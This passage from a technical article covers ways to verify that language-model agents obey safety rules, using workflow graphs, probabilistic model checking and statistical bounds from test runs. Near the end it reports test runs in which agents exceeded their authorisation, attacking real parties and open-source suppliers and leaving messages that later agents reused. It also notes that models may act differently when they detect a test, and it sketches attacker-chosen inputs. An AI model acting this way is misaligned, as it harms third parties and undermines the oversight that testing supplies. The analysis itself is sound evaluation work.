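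Zuzuárregui and Carpin try to catch such mistakes with example runs. One language model writes the robot's plan and another, working separately, writes the rule in temporal logic. The program Spot then generates runs that satisfy the rule, and a person or a language model from a different provider judges whether they fit the user's request. If they do, the model checker SPIN tests the plan against the rule. For the deployment rule, the example "deploy, approve" would reveal the mistake. However, a handful of examples may not include one that reveals the mistake, and the judge in their experiments was a language model, which can also be wrong.

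Their system also limits what a rule can express. It uses a part of LTL without the operator G, so that a finite run can always prove that a formula holds. The backup rule loses its second half, G ¬deleted, and becomes:

¬deleted U backed-up

This version errs on the side of safety. It rejects a plan that neither deletes anything nor makes a backup, even though the employer's rule allows such a plan.

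### Checking the workflow instead of the plan

Developers can avoid some of this translation by checking the program around the language model. Toolkits such as LangGraph and CrewAI let a developer fix the main steps of an agent's work as a graph. Its nodes are steps, such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval, and its edges are the permitted transitions. AgentProof, a program by Xavier and colleagues, extracts this graph from agents built with any of four toolkits and checks it before the agent runs.

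Some of the checks detect faults in the graph itself, such as a step with no way forward. In one example, an agent sorts emails by urgency and drafts replies, but the developer forgot to connect the drafting step for normal emails to the sending step. AgentProof reports the path that leads to the dead end. A test would find this fault only if it included a normal email.

Another check tests whether an agent can reach a sensitive tool without human approval:

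1. Remove every approval step from the graph.
2. Search for a path from the start to the sensitive tool.
3. If one remains, report it as a path without approval.

The same search works for the backup rule if the program removes the backup steps and looks for a path to the deletion. For other rules, AgentProof combines the graph with an automaton for the rule, as model checkers do, and searches the result. If the graph has V nodes and the automaton has Q states, there are at most V × Q combinations of node and state.

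This approach fully accounts for sampling in the choice between steps. The search follows every edge, however unlikely the model is to choose it, so the result doesn't depend on probabilities. Some of the paths may be impossible in practice and cause false alarms. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

AgentProof's developers tested it on 18 workflows, of which five had faults in the graph and ten had no human approval step. They wrote the workflows themselves and included faults on purpose, so these numbers show what the program can detect, not how common such faults are. In one workflow, AgentProof found a missing review that ten random simulated runs had not revealed. Its structural checks take about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 nodes.

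AgentProof does not examine the text that the model produces, including the command inside a call to *run command*. Xavier and colleagues' claim that the analysis has no false negatives holds only for the extracted graph and the names of its nodes. For LangGraph, AgentProof identifies a human approval step by the word "human" in its name. It would miss an approval step called "manager sign-off", and it would presumably count a step called "humanize text" as an approval. Its results also no longer hold if the agent changes the graph during a run, for example by adding another agent.

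An agent can reach a step and fail at it. If the graph leads from the backup to the deletion even when the backup fails, the search finds no path that avoids the backup, but the agent still deletes the records after a "disk full" error.

For a typical closed-loop agent, the graph is little more than one model step with edges to and from every tool. The search will always find that the agent can delete without a backup, which the employer already knows. Most of the methods that Dantas and colleagues found for checking before execution need a finite workflow fixed in advance, and this graph fixes almost nothing. The developer has to take the order of the steps out of the model's control, so that the only edge into the deletion comes from a backup that reported success. The backup rule then holds whatever the model generates, provided that the backup tool reports its results correctly and no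 other tool can remove records.

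## Computing the probability that a run breaks a rule

If an agent keeps control over the order of its steps, nobody can rule out a deletion without a backup, and the employer has to ask how likely one is. Planning researchers have studied actions with uncertain outcomes since at least the 1990s, and they have exact definitions of a good plan for such cases and algorithms for checking one. Most of this work applies to language-model agents in principle, but the algorithms need the agent's policy as an input, and nobody has written down a language model's policy.

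### Plans for actions that can fail

In 2003, Cimatti and colleagues defined three kinds of solution for problems in which an action can have several outcomes and nobody knows their probabilities. Planning researchers call these solutions plans, but each one is really a policy, in the form of a table that gives an action for each state. Belle and Levesque (2016), in *Foundations for Generalized Planning in Unbounded Stochastic Domains*, express the definitions as conditions on runs:

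- A weak plan has at least one run that ends in a goal state.
- In a strong cyclic plan, every run that ends does so in a goal state, and from any point in any run it is still possible to reach an end. Runs may contain loops.
- In a strong plan, every run that ends does so in a goal state, and no run visits the same state twice.

Suppose the backup tool can fail, and the database agent deletes the records and sends the report once it has a backup. Which kind of plan the agent has then depends on what it does when a backup fails.

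| After a failed backup, the agent | Plan | What the verdict promises |
|---|---|---|
| stops | weak | success is possible |
| tries again, as often as necessary | strong cyclic | success is certain in the long run, if outcomes are fair |
| uses a second backup tool that never fails | strong | success is certain within a limited number of steps |

A weak plan guarantees only that success is possible, which could mean once in a million runs. Strong cyclic plans depend on an assumption called fairness. Chrpa and Karpas, in *On Verifying Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature* (2024), use a version in which every possible outcome occurs infinitely often if the agent keeps returning to the same state. A disk that stays full violates this assumption, and the agent would keep trying forever.

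All three verdicts concern only the goal, so an agent that deletes the records even after a failed backup could have a strong plan for "records deleted and report sent". To include the safety rule, a developer can add a fact *violated*, which becomes true if a deletion comes before a backup and then stays true, and extend the goal to require that *violated* be false. A strong cyclic plan for this new goal never breaks the rule, because a run that broke it could no longer end in a goal state. A weak plan may break the rule in every run but one.

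The original definitions assume a finite number of states. Belle and Levesque show that if the state includes a count of failed attempts, the agent that keeps retrying never visits the same state twice. Its plan then counts as strong, although its runs can be arbitrarily long. Belle and Levesque suggest requiring a limit on the length of runs instead of forbidding loops.

They also claim that, if outcomes are discrete and every run can still end, the plan ends with probability 1. This is true if there are finitely many states, but not in general. Suppose an agent retries a backup until it succeeds. The first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, and each failure halves the chance for the next attempt, perhaps because failed attempts leave files that fill up the disk. Success always remains possible, but the probability that the agent ever succeeds is 42%. A language-model agent's history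 grows with every step, so a model that treats each history as a state can have this problem.

### How hard the check becomes

With probabilities, a checker can compute how good a plan is instead of only which kind it is. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (1998), define the value of a plan as the probability that it reaches the goal. In their example, someone wants to build a sand castle. Digging a moat works half the time. Building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. After two attempts at digging, there is a moat with probability 3/4, so the value of the fixed plan "dig, dig, build" is:

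3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 43.75%

A plan with branches can do better. One such plan is to dig until there is a moat, but at most three times, and then build. It succeeds with probability 46.9% and takes fewer actions on average. A plan that keeps trying until the castle stands succeeds with probability 1.

In the general case, Littman and colleagues compute a plan's value by pairing every step of the plan with every state of the world. These pairs are the states of a Markov chain, a model with fixed transition probabilities in which the next state depends only on the current one. The plan's value is the probability that this chain reaches a goal state.

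The difficulty of the calculation depends on how the developer describes the states. If the description lists every state, a program can compare a plan's value with a threshold in polynomial time, even if the plan has loops. But a world with 30 true-or-false facts can have more than a billion states. If the description uses facts, as PDDL does, the problem is PP-complete for plans without loops, with or without branches. This makes it as hard as deciding whether more than half of the possible assignments of true and false satisfy a logical formula. For plans with loops, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with polynomial memory.

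If each action has two possible outcomes, a plan of twenty actions can unfold in over a million ways, and the probability that a run breaks a rule is a sum over all of them. The classical validator avoids this exponential growth because it follows a single sequence of states. No known method always avoids it when actions have uncertain outcomes.

The check is still hard without the probabilities. In *On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events* (2024), Chrpa and Karpas study fixed sequences of actions when other events can happen between the actions. A sequence is robust if no series of events can block one of its actions or prevent the goal. Deciding whether a sequence is robust is PSPACE-complete. Every sequence that passes their polynomial-time test is robust, but some robust sequences fail it. If the login session can expire at any moment, no fixed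 sequence for the database agent is robust, because every later action requires *logged-in*. A policy can handle this by logging in again after each expiry.

### A policy that nobody has written down

Cimatti and colleagues' policy is a table and Littman and colleagues' plan is a graph, so a checker can read either in full. A language model instead computes each action from the text it receives. To find out what the agent would do after "disk full", the checker has to construct that situation, put it into a prompt and run the model.

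The distinction between weak and strong plans is also too coarse for such an agent. Unless the temperature is zero or the surrounding program restricts the agent's choices, it can always delete the records without a backup in some run. An agent that breaks the rule once in a billion runs and one that breaks it in a quarter of them would both have weak plans. To tell them apart, the employer needs the violation probability, the chance that a run breaks the rule.

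Few researchers have tried to compute the probability that a run breaks a rule. Of the 38 studies in Dantas and colleagues' survey, only ProbGuard is probabilistic. It estimates its model from observed behaviour, as AgentGuard does. The survey does not include two papers from September and October 2025 that obtain the probabilities or actions from the language model itself.

### From a policy to a Markov chain

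The usual starting point is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states with one initial state, a set of actions, and labels that give the facts true in each state. For each action a available in state s, Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking a leads to state s′. Many MDPs also include rewards, but safety checks don't need them.

An MDP leaves open which action the agent takes. The policy settles this with a probability π(a | s) for each action a in state s. Together, the MDP and the policy induce a Markov chain with these transition probabilities:

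P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′)

Developers can query such a chain in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which attaches a probability to a temporal formula. The query P≤0.01 (F *violated*) is true if the probability of ever reaching a state labeled *violated* is at most 1%. A probabilistic model checker can determine whether the query is true or compute the probability itself.

Suppose the database agent has just logged in. It makes a backup with probability 0.49, deletes the records immediately with probability 0.01, and asks the user a question with probability 0.50. After the user answers, the agent is in the same state as before. Once it has a backup, it can no longer break the rule.

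| Next action | Probability | Violation probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| back up | 0.49 | 0 |
| delete | 0.01 | 1 |
| ask the user | 0.50 | x |

The violation probability after the login, x, is the average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities:

x = 0.49 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.50x

This gives x = 0.01 / 0.50 = 2%. The agent deletes the records in 1% of its decisions, but half of its decisions lead back to the same choice, so it often chooses more than once. The query with a limit of 5% succeeds and the one with a limit of 1% fails. If the agent asked a question 90% of the time and made a backup 9% of the time, the same 1% chance of deletion per decision would give a violation probability of 10%.

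Action outcomes enter the calculation in the same way. If one backup in ten fails and the agent then chooses again, the probability of returning to x increases by 0.049, so the violation probability rises to 0.01 / 0.451, or about 2.2%. A larger chain has one such equation for each state, and the model checker solves them together.

### Querying the model in every state

In Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, the policy is a language model that the checker questions as it goes along. The user supplies an MDP and a PCTL query, and the program builds the chain as follows:

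1. An encoder I turns the current state into a prompt that describes the task and asks for the name of an action.
2. The language model f produces an answer.
3. A parser O converts the answer into an action. If the answer contains no valid action, the parser chooses a default action or reports an error.
4. The program looks up where this action can lead in the MDP and adds any new states to the chain.
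5. It repeats these steps for each new state until there are none left.

The policy is therefore π(s) = O(f(I(s))). The program never queries the language model about states the policy can't reach, so the chain can be much smaller than the MDP. The model checker Storm then computes the exact probability of a violation in the chain.

Gross and colleagues tested five small open models on three simple tasks. In Taxi, a car must not run out of fuel. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a 16-cell grid without falling into any of the four holes, but it moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. In Stock Market, a trader must not lose all its money and shares. For comparison, they trained a policy for each task by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy through trial and error. The table shows the computed probability of failure.

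| Policy | Taxi | Frozen Lake | Stock Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0% | 98% | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 97% | 15% |
| Gemma 3n | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0% | 18% | 0% |

Mistral probably scores 0% on Frozen Lake because it answers "UP" in every cell. Its chain has four states and ten transitions, which is what that policy would produce. The agent starts in the top row, where it can't move up, so it slips left and right along the edge forever and never reaches a hole or the goal. The zeros in Stock Market are also hard to interpret, because a trader that never buys a share can't go bankrupt. A developer therefore needs to query the probability of reaching the goal as well as the probability of a violation.

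The comparison with reinforcement learning is not entirely fair in Taxi. The prompt told the language models to drive to the gas station and gave only the car's position and fuel, while the trained policy's rewards depended on picking up and delivering passengers. The language models' chains had at most 11 states, while the trained policy's had 252. DeepSeek also gave two invalid answers in a chain of six states, so its good result is partly due to the parser's default action. The verification result applies to the encoder, language model and parser together, and changing the prompt's wording would require a new check.

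Most of the computing time went into running the language models. Llama took about 11 minutes for the 691 states of its Stock Market chain, while DeepSeek, a reasoning model, took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake. Checking the trained policies took at most five seconds. These language models are all far weaker than current ones, so the experiments are better evidence that the method works than of how safely language models act.

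The method requires a memoryless policy, meaning one that depends only on the current state. The policy must also be deterministic, which Gross and colleagues achieved by fixing the random seeds. Ollama, the software that ran the models, did not give them access to the token probabilities.

Fixing the seed would change the answer for the database agent. Suppose the seed gives the same random number each time the agent chooses an action after the login. If the number is below 0.49, the agent makes a backup and the violation probability is 0. If it is between 0.49 and 0.50, the agent deletes the records immediately and the probability is 1. If it is above 0.50, the agent keeps asking the user, so it never breaks the rule and never finishes. No seed gives the correct 2%, and the average over all seeds is only 1%, because an agent with a fixed seed never makes a different choice after asking.

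### Following several possible outputs

If the token probabilities are available, a program can follow more than one possible answer. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, do this for ordinary text. Their tool, LLMChecker, builds a Markov chain in which each state is a piece of text and each transition adds a token. A vocabulary of many thousands of tokens would make the complete chain far too large, so the user sets three limits:

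- α, the total probability at which the tool stops adding tokens, starting from the most likely one,
- k, the largest number of tokens it keeps at each step,
- L, the number of steps.

The tool sends all the tokens it discards at a step to one end state, which receives their combined probability. A separate program gives each text a number, such as its similarity to a protected passage, and the query refers to that number. In one test, the prompt was the opening words of *Lolita*. The probability that the next five tokens closely matched the original was 33% for Gemma-7B and 6% for Gemma-2B.

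The computing time varies greatly with how widely a model spreads its probability. The times in the examples below include building the chain and answering one query on a server with A100 GPUs.

| Model | α | k | Tokens generated | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 94 | 7 seconds |
| Gemma-2B | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 16,913 | 45 minutes |
| Mistral-7B | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 255,085 | 13 hours |
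| Llama-2-7B | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 20,953 | 31 minutes |

Gemma-7B was quick here because it produced no useful continuation of the prompt "The player won because". For Mistral, the probability that the text leaned towards male words was 3.65%.

For a query about whether something ever happens, this answer is only a lower bound, because LLMChecker doesn't follow the discarded continuations and some of them could also contain male words. The true probability is at most the computed one plus the total discarded probability. With α = 0.8, each step keeps at least 80% of the probability unless it reaches the 15-token limit first. If no step does, five steps keep at least 0.8⁵, or 33%, and discard at most 67%. Mistral's true figure could therefore be anything from 3.65% to about 71%. The real range is probably narrower, because the last token kept at each step often takes the total well above α.

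Gross and colleagues compared different limits in a test with Gemma-2B over two tokens. With α = 0.9 and practically no limit on k, the chain had 9,637 states and the probability was 0.5%. With k = 9, the chain had only 499 states, but the probability fell to 0.4%. Judging by these rounded figures, the smaller chain missed about a fifth of the probability.

This kind of shortcut works particularly badly for safety rules, because dangerous actions are often unlikely. Suppose each of the database agent's actions is a single token. After the login, "ask the user" and "back up" have a combined probability of 0.99. With α = 0.9, LLMChecker would keep those two actions, discard the deletion and compute a violation probability of zero. That result would be correct for the reduced chain, but the real agent's violation probability is 2%.

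A developer can get an upper bound on the violation probability by counting all the discarded probability as violations. But to show that the violation probability is at most 1% over 100 tokens, the tool could discard only about 0.01% of the probability at each step, so α would have to be about 0.9999. The tool would then have to keep many more tokens at every step, and each one makes the chain larger.

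Any result also depends on the prompt's wording. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with near-synonyms, the probability of a male-leaning text was noticeably higher for "athlete" and "champ" than for "contestant" and "jock".

### Long histories and open-ended actions

The 2% calculation assumed that the agent is in the same state before and after it asks the user. A real agent has the question and the answer in its history, and they may change what it does next. Suppose that after one question it never asks another, and then deletes the records without a backup in 5% of cases. The violation probability is now:

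0.01 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 3.5%

The chain needs separate states for "has not asked" and "has asked", because the agent's probabilities differ between them. If any detail of the history might affect the next action, every history needs its own state. This restores the Markov property, since the current state then contains everything the model receives, but the number of states grows very quickly.

The agent with four actions and two possible replies to each has 512 possible histories after three steps and more than a billion after ten. Querying the language model for its next action in each of those billion histories would take 34 years at one second per query, which is roughly Llama's speed in Stock Market. If the model is seeded, only the replies can vary, which leaves 1,024 histories after ten steps. The exact method therefore needs far fewer queries with a seeded model, but seeding removes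 the randomness that the employer wanted to measure.

Merging histories makes the chain smaller. For example, a developer could keep only the facts *logged-in*, *backed-up* and *deleted*, and ignore the wording of the conversation. The result is exact only if the agent's probabilities are the same in all the histories that share a state. Checking this for a language model requires querying it in those histories.

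Open-ended actions cause a separate problem because the MDP must specify where each action leads, and for the tool *run command*, every possible command is a different action. Even with a short list of actions, a model that reasons before it answers can write countless different texts that end in "delete", and the exact probability of the deletion is the sum of their probabilities. LLMChecker's largest experiment took 13 hours for five tokens, and a reasoning model may write thousands before it acts.

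The MDP also has to contain the probabilities of the tools' replies, such as how often the backup tool returns "disk full". Querying the language model does not reveal these, so someone has to know them or estimate them from data. An error in them changes the result even if the rest of the calculation is exact. If the backup's true failure rate is 50% instead of the 10% in the MDP, the agent from the worked example has a violation probability of 3.9% instead of 2.2%.

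## What a sample of runs can establish

Calculating the exact probability that the agent breaks the backup rule requires the agent's probabilities in every situation it can reach. An employer who doesn't have them can instead give the agent many test requests on a copy of the database, count the runs that break the rule, and use the count to estimate or bound the violation probability. Researchers in formal methods call this statistical model checking.

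The checker can treat the agent as a black box. As Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues explain in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026), it only needs to run the system and evaluate what happens. Their tool, MultiVeStA, requires three operations from a simulator: restart with a new random seed, take one step, and return the value of the quantity under study. For the database agent, these would be restoring the copy of the database, letting the agent take its next action, and reporting whether the agent has deleted records without a backup.

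The number of possible histories no longer matters, because the number of test runs depends only on how precise the answer has to be.

### How many clean runs a bound needs

Suppose the agent completes 100 test runs without breaking the rule. An agent with a 2% chance of breaking it on each run would do this about 13% of the time, because 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. So the clean record doesn't rule out a violation probability of 2%, though it makes one of 10% very implausible.

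The exact binomial bound makes this precise. For x violations in n runs, the 95% upper bound is the violation probability u at which the chance of seeing x or fewer violations is exactly 5%:

Σᵢ₌₀ˣ C(n, i) · uⁱ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. With no violations, only the first term remains, so (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05 and

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 100 runs finish without a violation, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound u on the violation probability is 2.95%. A single violation would raise it to 4.66%. For larger samples of n runs without violations, 3/n is a good approximation of u.

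The 95% describes the method. If developers tested many agents this way, the bound would be lower than the true failure rate for at most 5% of them. It isn't the probability that this agent's failure rate is below 2.95%, which also depends on what the employer had reason to believe before the test.

| Upper bound wanted | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

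The test can also reject agents that meet the requirement. An agent with a violation probability of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a violation. A developer who wants to allow for one violation has to plan about 4,740 runs.

Large companies can collect samples of this size. OpenAI ran a simulation with GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship model, that used more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent Codex. If a type of violation never occurred in 54,000 independent runs, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.0055%.

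Another common tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the observed share of violations p̂ is likely to be from the true probability p:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

To estimate p within one percentage point with 95% confidence, a developer sets ε = 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05, which gives 18,445 runs. That is enough for any p, but far more than necessary when violations are rare. If p is near 2%, about 750 runs usually give the same precision. Hoeffding's inequality also gives weak upper bounds when every run is clean. After 100 clean runs, its one-sided version gives an upper bound of 12.2% instead of 2.95%, and lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 1.5 million clean runs.

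### What the runs cost

Blando and colleagues measured the computational overhead of adding a language model to a simulation. They used Schelling's model of segregation, in which two groups of simulated people live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. On a grid of 400 cells, a small Qwen model at temperature zero classified one person's neighbours, and ordinary code handled everyone else. MultiVeStA estimated the share of satisfied people at each of 60 steps, with 95% confidence intervals at most 0.1 wide.

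Both versions needed 20 simulations. The original took about two seconds in total, and the version with the language model took 8,917 seconds, or roughly 7.3 seconds for each of its 1,220 calls to the model. Statistical tests found no difference between the two versions' results.

We can learn little about the language model from that last finding. About 320 people live on the grid, so one person's satisfaction changes the share by about 0.3 percentage points, while the confidence intervals were up to ten points wide. Averaging over so many people also leaves little variation between simulations, so 20 were enough. A violation either happens in a run or doesn't, so measuring how often violations happen takes much larger samples. At the same speed of 446 seconds per simulation, 2,995 runs would take over 15 days on one machine, and 18,445 would take about 95 days.

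### Stopping early

The bound is invalid if a developer, to save time, watches the results and stops as soon as they look good. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of a violation on each run, and the developer starts a new batch of 100 runs whenever the last batch contained a violation. The chance that at least one of the first ten batches has no violations is 76%. The chance is the same if the developer also changes a few words of the prompt after each failed batch and the changes make no difference.

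Sequential tests allow stopping early without this problem. Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons introduced them to probabilistic model checking in 2002, using a test that the statistician Abraham Wald had developed in the 1940s. The employer chooses two limits, for example that a violation probability of 0.5% is acceptable and 2% is not, and an error rate of about 5% for each kind of mistake. The test then keeps a score:

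1. The score starts at 1.
2. After each run, the program multiplies it by the probability of that result at 2%, divided by its probability at 0.5%. A violation multiplies the score by 4, and a clean run by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985.
3. If the score reaches 19, the program rejects the agent. If it falls to 1/19, the program accepts it. Otherwise the test continues.

The number 19 is 95% divided by 5%. An agent that never breaks the rule passes after 194 runs, and each violation adds about 91 to the number of clean runs needed to pass. An agent that breaks the rule three times in the first 80 runs fails. Agents with a violation rate at either limit, 0.5% or 2%, need between 200 and 350 runs on average, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates needs 523. Agents with rates between the limits take longest, and the test may pass or fail them.

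The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, released a related tool, optstop, in 2026. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tool stops sampling once the estimate of a model's performance is precise enough or has stopped changing. In *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, Pilditch reports that optstop cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs in an evaluation with 200 tasks and ten repetitions of each.

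AISI tested optstop on ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics problems and writing tasks. Savings of that size would leave too few runs to put a low upper bound on the rate of a rare violation. Removing 97% of 2,000 runs leaves 60, and 60 runs without a violation give an upper bound of 4.9%. AISI recognises this problem, and optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. This safeguard would apply to rare violations only if the tester counted a violation as a "success".

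### One success in k runs, or k successes in a row

Tests of programming ability often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This suits a developer who can try several versions of a program and keep the one that works. An employer can't discard the bad runs when each run carries out a deletion, so the relevant probability is that every run follows the rule.

τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that Yao and colleagues published in 2024, introduced pass^k for this purpose. It is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the two measures are:

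pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on reliability models for agents, gives the example of a refund agent that solves 72% of τ-bench tasks at the first attempt. If it had a 72% chance of success on every task, pass@5 would be 99.8% and pass^5 would be 19%. The database agent, which has a 2% chance of violating the rule in each run, has a 36% chance of completing 50 runs without a violation.

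For a task with c successes in n attempts, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only successes, C(c, k) / C(n, k). With eight successes in ten attempts, the estimate of pass^2 is 28/45, or about 62%. Squaring the observed success rate of 80% gives 64%, and this method overestimates pass^2 slightly on average.

pass^k is easy to misread because it is averaged over tasks. Consider two agents that both keep the backup rule in 98% of runs. The first has a 2% chance of breaking it on every kind of request. The second always breaks it on 2% of requests and never on the others. For k = 50, pass^k is 36% for the first agent and 98% for the second, because repeating a request that the second agent handles safely never produces a violation. But if 50 different requests arrive at random, each agent has a 36% chance of handling them all without a violation. pass^k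 therefore measures how reliably an agent repeats its success on a given task, not how long it will work without a violation.

### What has to be true of the runs

The bound of 2.95% is valid if the runs are independent, the agent does not change, the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones, and the judge evaluates the runs correctly. Any of these assumptions can fail without any sign in the count.

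Runs are not independent if one affects the next. A backup left over from the first run might make all the later runs look safe, so the tester has to restore the database before each run. Repeating requests also makes the runs dependent. Suppose the 100 runs consist of ten runs on each of ten requests, and the agent either always or never breaks the rule on a given request. The sample then contains only ten independent observations, and the upper bound for the average over requests is 26%. One run on each of 100 randomly drawn requests would avoid this.

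Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that the usual assumption of independent, identically distributed data is untenable for language-model agents. One of their reasons is that each step depends on the steps before it. The bound here counts each run once, so dependence within a run doesn't affect it, though it would be a serious problem for a bound that counted steps. They also point out that the same instructions may lead to different plans, but this is compatible with the assumption, because independent draws from a fixed distribution can differ too.

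The requirement that the agent stay the same covers the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the tools. Bensalem and colleagues note that developers have to re-estimate the probabilities from new runs after a model update. The change can be large. On ContractBench, the success rate fell by 22 percentage points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. If results keep arriving after deployment, a developer can use confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the developer checks the data. They are wider than ordinary intervals, and a change in the model still makes the older data misleading.

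Test runs can differ from real ones in ways that seem unimportant but change the probability of a violation. Suppose the agent deletes records without a backup in 20% of the runs in which the disk is full, and never otherwise. If the disk is full in 1% of test runs, the violation probability is 0.2%, and the agent has an 82% chance of completing 100 test runs without a violation. If the disk is full in 10% of real runs, the violation probability in use is 2%.

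The judge's mistakes carry over into the result. If the judge misses half of all violations, 100 runs with no flagged violations support an upper bound of 5.9% on the violation probability instead of 2.95%. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe runs, it will report about 30 false violations and three real ones in 3,000 runs of an agent whose true violation probability is 0.1%. For the backup rule, a program that reads the complete log of database commands can avoid most such errors. A judge that checks only the final state will miss the violation, as the benchmark's evaluator did in Soteria's airline tests.

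When a language model has to judge the runs, people can check a random sample of its judgments. Suppose it flags 3% of 10,000 runs as violations. Reviewers read 500 of the 10,000 runs, including 15 that it flagged, and find that ten of the 15 are real violations and that it missed none. The model overcounted by five in 500, or one percentage point, so they subtract that from 3% and estimate the violation probability at 2%. The correction is uncertain by almost a percentage point either way because it rests on only 500 runs. It also helps little if the model overlooks a very rare type of violation, because that type probably doesn't occur in the 500 runs.

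### The AI Security Institute's counts

AISI has published two sets of figures on how often agents take unauthorised actions. The first, in its *Incident Report*, covers 122 runs in July 2026, in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In ten runs, an agent also acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence that they did real harm.

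The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and some they weren't, but didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task.

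Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%, and the exact upper bound would be 13.5%, but both figures pool seven models, so neither describes any particular agent. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one of its 35 runs, so the other nine runs were among Mythos 5's 43, a rate of 21%. The other five models had no such actions in a combined 44 runs. That is about nine runs per model, and nine runs without such an action give an upper bound of 28%.

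The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI describes most of the 19 actions as part of a single line of activity. The ten runs prove that agents can behave this way, but they are weak evidence of how often an agent would do so in a fresh run.

The second set of figures comes from a simulation that AISI reported in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a trade press article in Help Net Security, gives the share of runs in which each model completed an unauthorised attack on the suppliers of open-source software: 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The cyber filters were off again, and no live systems were involved. When GPT-6 Astra asked for permission, as it often did, it received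 an automated reply to use its best judgement. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task to listed local systems, GPT-6 Astra occasionally completed an attack.

AISI says GPT-6 Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models. The article doesn't give the number of runs. If it was the same for each model, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by GPT-6 Astra and three by GPT-5.6 Sol. With no attacks in 48 runs, GPT-5.5's attack rate would have an upper bound of about 6%, so it would be too early to call GPT-5.5 safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

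AISI considers the main limitation of its test to be that a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a simulation. The choice of tasks matters at least as much. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software-security company Socket, quotes results from OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. AISI's test ranks the same two models in the opposite order. Both results can be correct, because the probability of a violation depends on the distribution of tasks as well as on the agent.

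Small samples limit claims about capability in the same way. In a later AISI test of attacks on a simulated company network, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 uninterrupted runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The exact 95% lower bounds on their success probabilities are 78% and 76%. These bounds apply to a network where a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

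### When someone chooses the input

All these numbers are averages over some distribution of requests, so they don't measure the risk from an attacker who chooses what the agent reads. Suppose a certain sentence in a customer's record always makes the agent delete everything, and one request in a million involves a record that contains it by chance. The average violation probability is then 0.0001%, and a test of 2,995 random requests has a 0.3% chance of including the sentence. An attacker who knows the sentence and can write it into a record can trigger the deletion every time.

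Ordinary testing estimates the average of p(x), the probability of a violation on input x, while an attacker looks for the maximum. Random samples give no useful upper bound on that maximum, so testers also search for bad inputs on purpose, which is called red-teaming. A successful attack proves that the agent is vulnerable, but an unsuccessful search shows only that these testers found no attack with their methods and budget.

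An attacker can also try repeatedly. An input that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. The attacker needs only one of k attempts to succeed (pass@k), while the employer needs the model to behave correctly in all k runs (pass^k). Limiting the number of attempts helps, and so do measures that don't depend on the model's behaviour, such as a database account that can't delete anything.

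### Estimating rare failures

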